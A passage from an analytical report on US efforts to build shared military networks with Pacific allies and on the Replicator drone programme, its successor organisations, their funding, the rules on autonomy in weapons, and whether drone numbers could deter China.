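The Mission Network had not replaced the older systems either. Scott Senerius, of the command's communications staff, worked with foreign disclosure officers to label data so that it could pass through the other networks feeding the map. These officers decide what other countries may see. The data also had to pass through "cross domain solutions", which are controlled gateways between networks with different security levels. A year earlier, the Pentagon had been testing a secret-level network without such gateways aboard the British aircraft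 carrier HMS Prince of Wales, according to Defense One's *Secure comms with allies is hard. The Pentagon wants to change that* (2025). Neither account of Balikatan describes anyone attacking the network, so the exercise is weak evidence that the network would survive a war.

Reports from the weeks around TechNet 2026 describe work on a shared network as unfinished. On 26 October, *At last, Army seeing progress in Pacific network* (Williams, 2026) reported that recent exercises suggested the Army and its foreign partners were "moving closer to a single-screen data system". A week later, *The Pentagon’s IT agency wants to bridge network gaps in the Pacific* (Williams, 2026) quoted the command's deputy commander as saying that the old ways of connecting with partners "are simply no longer sufficient".

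DISA is building the Coalition Information Environment, a common foundation for the Pentagon's partner networks. DefenseScoop reports that the agency planned to demonstrate it at Olympus Fires, release a "minimum viable capability" by January 2027 and later extend it to Europe. The first release will contain only the initial features worth giving to users. Executive Gov reports that the design has three layers so that missions can continue if part of the network fails. DISA is also trying to join up the American regional commands' networks. DefenseScoop's *DISA moving out on Mission Network-as-a-Service effort in 2026* (2026) describes this as one of the agency's main priorities for the year.

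### Is policy really the obstacle?

Officers who run these networks often blame policy for the delays. Burroughs told Defense One, "Technologically, there's nothing that we can't do," but said policy has to dictate what the military may do. Colonel Alton Johnson, the head of communications at Army Pacific, told a TechNet panel much the same, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Indo-Pacific Leaders Say Coalition Comms ‘Not a Technical Problem’*. The claim is convenient for people responsible for the technology, but good evidence supports part of it.

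I Corps spent a year building and testing a network for the United States, Japan and Australia, with the modest goal of letting an Australian email a Japanese officer. The text of the message arrived, but the engineers had set the network to remove any attachment because the three countries had no common policy on sharing data. The engineers could presumably have let attachments through soon after the governments agreed on a policy.

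Some of the trouble comes from American habits. Officers often mark documents "Secret//NOFORN", which bars every foreign national from seeing them. Colonel Jared Voneida, then DISA's commander in the Pacific, told TechNet in 2024 that the command had ordered his agency to stop, "because we're killing ourselves and our releasability with our allies and partners". Villasana (2024) also reports, in *DISA Pacific commander urges network resilience and outlines strategic priorities*, that Voneida had trouble getting users to label information correctly. Better software won't fix this by itself, because a network that enforces labels correctly will still hide a harmless weather report from every ally if its author marked it NOFORN.

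The Pentagon's Office of Inspector General largely supports the officers. It found that the technology for labelling and sharing data was "outpacing the policy", and that the Pentagon's plan might not comply with its existing rules on sharing data with foreigners. The Pentagon also had no standard for labelling data on partner networks, so two headquarters could label the same information differently. In March 2025 the Pentagon approved a common method for judging the risks of such networks, but in July it still had to give the inspector general a labelling policy.

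The data-sharing problems at Yama Sakura 89, a 2025 command exercise in Japan, are harder to explain by policy alone. McLachlan (2026), a logistics officer in the American division that took part, describes them in *C2 Next for Coalition Sustainment*. Although the Americans and Australians both used an existing coalition network and only the Japanese used their own, the staffs ended up with three separate views of the battlefield. The Japanese counted fuel in litres and the Americans in gallons, and the Australians couldn't see either system digitally. Liaison officers carried information by hand and compared maps and reports side by side until they understood the situation.

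Better release rules might have let the three armies connect more of their systems, but they would still have had to convert gallons to litres and match the different symbols on their maps. McLachlan wants AI to do that. His text dates the exercise to early 2025, but a photo caption puts the closing ceremony on 31 August. If the caption is right, officers were still carrying reports by hand at the end of the summer in which Paparo had promised full capability.

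The 30 IT gaps that Brigadier General Smith announced at TechNet 2025 also suggest that policy isn't the only problem. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *INDOPACOM Tasks Industry with Addressing IT Challenges in Theater*, one of the biggest was that he had "very little visibility" of the civilian and defence infrastructure that supports American bases. He also couldn't move cyber defence teams across the region fast enough to respond to an intrusion. He complained that "everyone does their own thing" when the armed services build networks for partners, which is a failure of American organisation. The article names only a few of the 30 gaps, so it is unclear how many a change of policy would close.

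Training is also in short supply. Colonel Toby Hlad of DISA said the military needed to be "going at light speed" in teaching people to defend a zero-trust cloud, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pacific Cyber Leaders Urge Units to Move Faster on Zero Trust*. The officers are probably right that they can connect almost any two computers, but their case is less convincing for a network that thousands of people from many countries must use correctly while China attacks it.

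### Where allies' data might go

Johnson told the TechNet panel that partners want to control their data and are comfortable sharing it with some countries but not others. Japan, for example, might tell the United States where a submarine is without wanting every other American partner to know. Separate networks made it hard for such information to reach the wrong country, but on a single network Japan has to trust the software that enforces the labels and the people who apply them.

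The Americans also worry about their partners. Hale said that many coalition networks now include "non-traditional" partners, and that a country working with the United States today "may not be our ally in six months". With labels and identity checks, the command could cut off a former partner without building a new network for everyone else, but it couldn't take back what that partner had already seen. Allies could reasonably worry that they, too, would be unable to take back data they had shared if their relations with Washington worsened.

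A shared network can also expose one country to another's poor security. General Ray Phariss, who led the Army's signal command in the Pacific, warned the same panel that partners' cyber defences were uneven. Zero trust should limit the damage from a break-in. In July 2025, DoD OIG was conducting a separate audit of how well the command's own controls protected information in its partner networks.

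Phariss said that a network "can only mirror" the agreements between the countries on it, and that engineers can't build the right one until those agreements are clear. He also wanted the military to stop setting up networks for an exercise and taking them down afterwards. The coordination centre that opened at the Philippine military's headquarters in time for Balikatan might help, since Paparo expects to run future exercises and naval activities from it. Regular use would let allies check in peacetime whether the labels keep their data where they want it.

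## What did Replicator deliver, and what replaced it?

The shared network is only useful if commanders have enough weapons for it to direct. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised that its Replicator programme would field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. It had delivered hundreds by the deadline. The Trump administration has since asked Congress to give Replicator's successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), about 240 times its previous budget, but Congress hadn't done so by late November 2026.

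### Mass against mass

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator as an answer to China's advantage in numbers. In a war over Taiwan, China would have more ships, missiles and people close to the fighting, while the United States would have to bring most of its forces across the Pacific. Hicks wanted to offset that advantage with "attritable" systems, cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. "We'll counter the PLA's mass with mass of our own," she said of China's People's Liberation Army, according to The Washington Times (2025).

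David Berger, a former head of the Marine Corps, had reached a similar view before Replicator existed. In the transcript of Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), he says the United States was losing its technological lead, China could out-produce it, and autonomous systems were a way to "make yourself bigger than you are".

Planners worked out Replicator's military goals directly with Indo-Pacific Command, according to The Washington Times' sources. Admiral Paparo has spoken of using drones to turn the Taiwan Strait into a "hellscape", so crowded and deadly that Chinese forces could hardly operate there. This is deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail. An invasion depends on ships to carry troops and keep them supplied, so it might fail if drones sank enough of those ships, or delayed them until American submarines and bombers arrived, even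 if the rest of the Chinese navy survived.

At TechNet in November 2023, Admiral Aquilino asked for ways to make it harder for an adversary to operate. Hellscape would do that, though so would jamming or mines. Lieutenant General Rudd warned at the 2025 conference that nothing else would work without a network, and this applies especially to drones that have to share targets.

### What the Pentagon bought

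Hicks aimed to field "multiple thousands" of systems by August 2025. The Pentagon kept the exact target secret, even from some executives whose companies had Replicator contracts. It chose the systems in two batches, or tranches. The table lists the main systems it has named, based mostly on the U.S. Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (2024).

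| System and maker | Tranche | Purpose | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 (AeroVironment) | 1 | Loitering munition, which circles in search of a target and then dives into it | Army |
| Altius-600 (Anduril) | 2 | Loitering munition | Marine Corps |
| Ghost-X (Anduril) and C-100 (Performance Drone Works) | 2 | Small drones for scouting and finding targets | Army |
| Enterprise Test Vehicle (four competing makers) | 2 | Prototypes for cheaper long-range strikes | Air Force |

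The second tranche also included classified sea drones and low-cost weapons for long-range strikes.

Hicks said the programme would cost $1 billion over fiscal years 2024 and 2025. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, ran Replicator. Its deputy director at the time, Aditi Kumar, told the Brookings audience that officials first took money from programmes that weren't going to spend it in time. This let them start quickly, but Replicator never had its own budget line, which made its costs hard for Congress to follow.

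Some of the money went on software that the Pentagon calls "integrated enablers". It is meant to coordinate hundreds or thousands of drones of different types, even when an enemy jams their signals. If 200 drones reach a fleet of 200 ships and each picks a target at random, some will pick the same ship and about 73 ships will escape untouched. Drones that can divide up the targets can attack all 200. Kumar said thousands of pieces of hardware were "not that helpful" to a commander who had no way to orchestrate them.

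### Hundreds by the deadline

T.S. Allen directed the drone phase of Replicator until about two months before the deadline. He told the Brookings audience that when he left, his team had delivered hundreds of drones and had thousands more on contract. He called this "mission accomplished" and said the goal had been on track (Maher 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*).

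DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* attributes the figure of hundreds to several current and former officials. The Congressional Research Service also gave this figure, but cited only one former defence official. That official could have been Allen, so the two accounts may not be independent. The Pentagon hasn't released the number.

Allen's "mission accomplished" is too generous, because the goal was to field drones, and drones on order have not been fielded. But if thousands were on order, much of the programme was late, which is better than a collapse.

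Replicator's defenders also say it was meant to teach the Pentagon to buy faster. The Pentagon gave contracts to more than 30 companies, three-quarters of which weren't traditional defence contractors. Allen described an Army brigade that had no modern drones when its commander took over. Replicator supplied it with Switchblades, Ghost-Xs and C-100s, and the commander found in exercises that they were among his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. Allen thought the programme's most important effect would be at sea, where it helped the Navy start building an uncrewed fleet. On land, he conceded, the military probably needed about ten times what Replicator had delivered.

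Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that it had not used Replicator as a template for its own reforms, and called the programme one of many examples of officials going around the normal buying system. Administrations have reasons to play down their predecessors' achievements, so the statement doesn't show that officials learned nothing from Replicator.

Critics blame the systems themselves. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that some were unreliable, while others cost too much or took too long to make in large numbers. Some were unfinished or existed only as concepts when the Pentagon chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones, which was essential to the idea.

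Tests in summer 2025 support the complaint about software. Two autonomous boats collided off California after a software fault, and DIU paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which was also supplying software for Replicator. Kumar responded that "blowing up some boats" is what testing is for. That is a fair defence of an experiment, but Replicator had promised to field thousands of systems by August 2025.

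Responsible Statecraft also compares the Switchblade 600, which costs well over $100,000, with Ukrainian drones that cost as little as $300. The comparison exaggerates the waste, because the cheapest drones fly much shorter distances and carry less explosive. But even if each Switchblade cost only $100,000, Replicator's $1 billion would have bought just 10,000 of them, with nothing left for boats or software.

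The Washington Times' sources gave other reasons for the delay, including slow contracting, wildfires in California and the new administration's lack of interest in a Biden-era programme. Most of the sources spoke anonymously, and some had worked on Replicator or sold to it, so it is hard to say how much each cause mattered.

### From Replicator to a planned command

In 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator's drones from DIU to DAWG, a new group within Special Operations Command, which is known for developing and buying equipment quickly. Replicator's second phase, which covered defences against drones, went to an Army-led task force. Some insiders worried that the other services would have less access to the programme.

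In April 2026 Hegseth told a House committee that he would soon announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare. According to the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts, a sub-unified command is a permanent organisation within one of the military's eleven main commands, such as US Forces Korea, which is part of Pacific Command.

On 29 June he created a single manager for uncrewed systems, with authority over DAWG and the counter-drone task force. Under the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), the manager directs the services' drone budgets and decides when a system is ready for mass production. The memorandum excludes existing major programmes, the larger classes of aerial drone and the Navy's current programme for medium-sized uncrewed ships. These exclusions include some of the systems best able to cover the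 Pacific's distances.

The manager also oversees operational tests and sets safety standards. This could get working drones to the forces sooner, since one office can settle disputes that used to involve several. But the official under the most pressure to deliver drones also judges whether they are ready, and might be slow to stop a bad one.

By 30 September the planned command had grown. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a four-star officer will lead it and that it will have "service-like authorities", so it can buy equipment as well as use it. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each armed service will set up its own component.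 A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command, with a target date of 1 October 2027.

The Pentagon needs legislation for this. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already put a similar command in its version of the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026). But Senate Democrats blocked that bill in July over the war with Iran. The House passed its own version a week later by 216 votes to 212, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026).

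### What Congress has funded

DAWG had $225.9 million in fiscal year 2026. For 2027 the administration requested $54.6 billion, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*. Only $1 billion of that is in the base budget. The rest depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority.

In October 2026 Hegseth was still asking for roughly $50 billion through reconciliation. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, also lists a $53.6 billion budget request for "Drone Dominance" and cautions that the two figures might not refer to the same money. They probably do, since DAWG's request minus the $1 billion in the base budget is exactly $53.6 billion. Less than a third of that sum, $16.9 billion, is for buying uncrewed systems, while $14.4 billion is for defences against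 them and $13.5 billion is for keeping forces supplied under attack.

Congress seems unlikely to provide anything close to this. The administration wanted a reconciliation bill with $350 billion for defence, but in July House Republicans were discussing $73 billion for the Pentagon and intelligence agencies together (Sivak and Touchberry, *Senate GOP skeptical of House's defense bill push*, 2026). On 18 November Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion was not going to happen (The Hill, *Top Republican says $350 billion defense reconciliation topline is ‘not gonna happen’*, 2026).

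The ordinary budget was late too. Hadley (2026) reports in *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold* that a stopgap law froze Pentagon spending levels until 11 December. With just over two weeks left, Congress still had to pass either a full budget or another stopgap, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

Senate appropriators have proposed an additional $3 billion for DAWG in the regular budget, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Defense, 2027*, but the bill isn't law. The wording suggests that this would come on top of the $1 billion already requested there. If so, DAWG would get about 7% of what the administration wanted, which would still be almost 18 times its 2026 budget.

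The dispute is partly about whether one-time money can build an industry. Defense One's commentary argues that reconciliation funds have an advantage because DAWG could spend them over five years, and it lacks the contracting staff to spend $54.6 billion in one. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that companies invest in factories when they can expect steady orders. It adds that almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of that law's money. The committee's argument is stronger if the aim is to keep producing drones for years, as a long war with China would require.

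### Can one rule govern a swarm?

Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is the Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must also review most weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, once before development and again before fielding.

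Defense One's commentary from spring 2026 treats the directive as current policy. Hegseth's June memorandum doesn't amend it, but gives the new manager a role in any revision of autonomy policy. In a speech in October, Hegseth asked officials to tell him "which rules can be signed away" without new legislation. Oliverio's account of the speech doesn't mention a particular rule, but a defence secretary could rewrite the directive without Congress.

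According to the commentary, unnamed lawmakers increasingly worry that the directive can't cope with drone swarms. The commentary argues that keeping a human in the loop becomes mathematically impossible with thousands of drones. If 1,000 drones each found a target within ten minutes, a single operator would have an average of 0.6 seconds to judge each one.

That isn't decisive, because the directive doesn't require a person to approve every attack. A commander could exercise judgement beforehand by limiting the swarm to certain types of warship in one stretch of water for the next two hours. Whether this is enough depends on how well the drones recognise their targets and how many civilians are nearby. The Taiwan Strait is a busy shipping route, and China has practised moving troops on civilian ferries, so a swarm could easily sink the wrong ship or spare one full of soldiers.

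The directive can therefore cover a swarm on paper, but the Pentagon decides what counts as "appropriate". It could comply with very little human judgement, especially if officials are under orders to field hundreds of thousands of weapons quickly.

### Would more drones deter China?

The number of drones matters a great deal if they can reach the fight. Suppose each drone has a 5% chance of disabling a landing ship, and software keeps any two from choosing the same ship. Then 300 drones would disable about 15 ships and 3,000 would disable about 150. Chinese leaders might accept losing 15 ships but would probably think hard about losing 150. On these assumptions, the number of drones Replicator promised could defeat an invasion, while the number it delivered by the deadline could be only a nuisance. But if Chinese jamming cut each drone's chance to 0.5%, 3,000 drones would disable only about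 15 ships, the same as 300 drones at 5%.

The cheapest drones are the least able to cover long distances. Oliverio describes an Army plan to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, or just under $3,000 each. Ryan Gury, whose company makes the C-100, told The Washington Times that troops can now hit a target 20 miles away with a small drone. The Taiwan Strait is about 80 miles wide at its narrowest, and Guam, the nearest large American base on US soil, is some 1,700 miles from Taiwan. Small drones could attack landing craft near the beaches, but only if they were already on Taiwan or were carried close to it. Ukraine's allies can send it drones overland, but Taiwan is an island that China could try to blockade.

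Long-range weapons and sea drones suit the Pacific better than short-range quadcopters, but they cost more. The Pentagon also kept them more secret than the rest of Replicator, and the Enterprise Test Vehicle was still a prototype when Hicks announced it. A total that combines them with quadcopters therefore gives little indication of how many drones could attack an invasion fleet.

China's industry also makes it difficult to match mass with mass. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones, and Berger said its government can direct production at a speed that is hard to match. In his June memorandum, Hegseth said that America's adversaries together make millions of uncrewed systems a year, and admitted that the United States has been slow to field them at scale. China could also use its own drones to attack American and Taiwanese drone launch sites.

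The United States may not need as many drones as China, though. If Paparo is right that drones favour the defence, a smaller number might stop a landing, particularly if they were in place when it began. If the first attempt failed and the war went on, China's larger factories would matter more. Drones still on order would do little in the first days of a war, although they might discourage China from planning an attack for later.

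Secrecy could help too, since Hicks promised drones that would be "harder to plan for". If Chinese planners don't know how many drones there are or where they are, they may have to prepare for the worst. But they can also read the public reports of a missed target, and might conclude that there is less to fear than Hicks suggested.

If the reconciliation money doesn't arrive, the Pentagon may pay for drones by giving up other weapons. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said in June that it would consider cutting "exquisite" systems, meaning expensive and highly capable ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Some traditional weapons may well be worth less than the drones the Pentagon could buy instead. But if it cut long-range missiles to pay for short-range drones, it would have more weapons but fewer that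 could reach the Strait.
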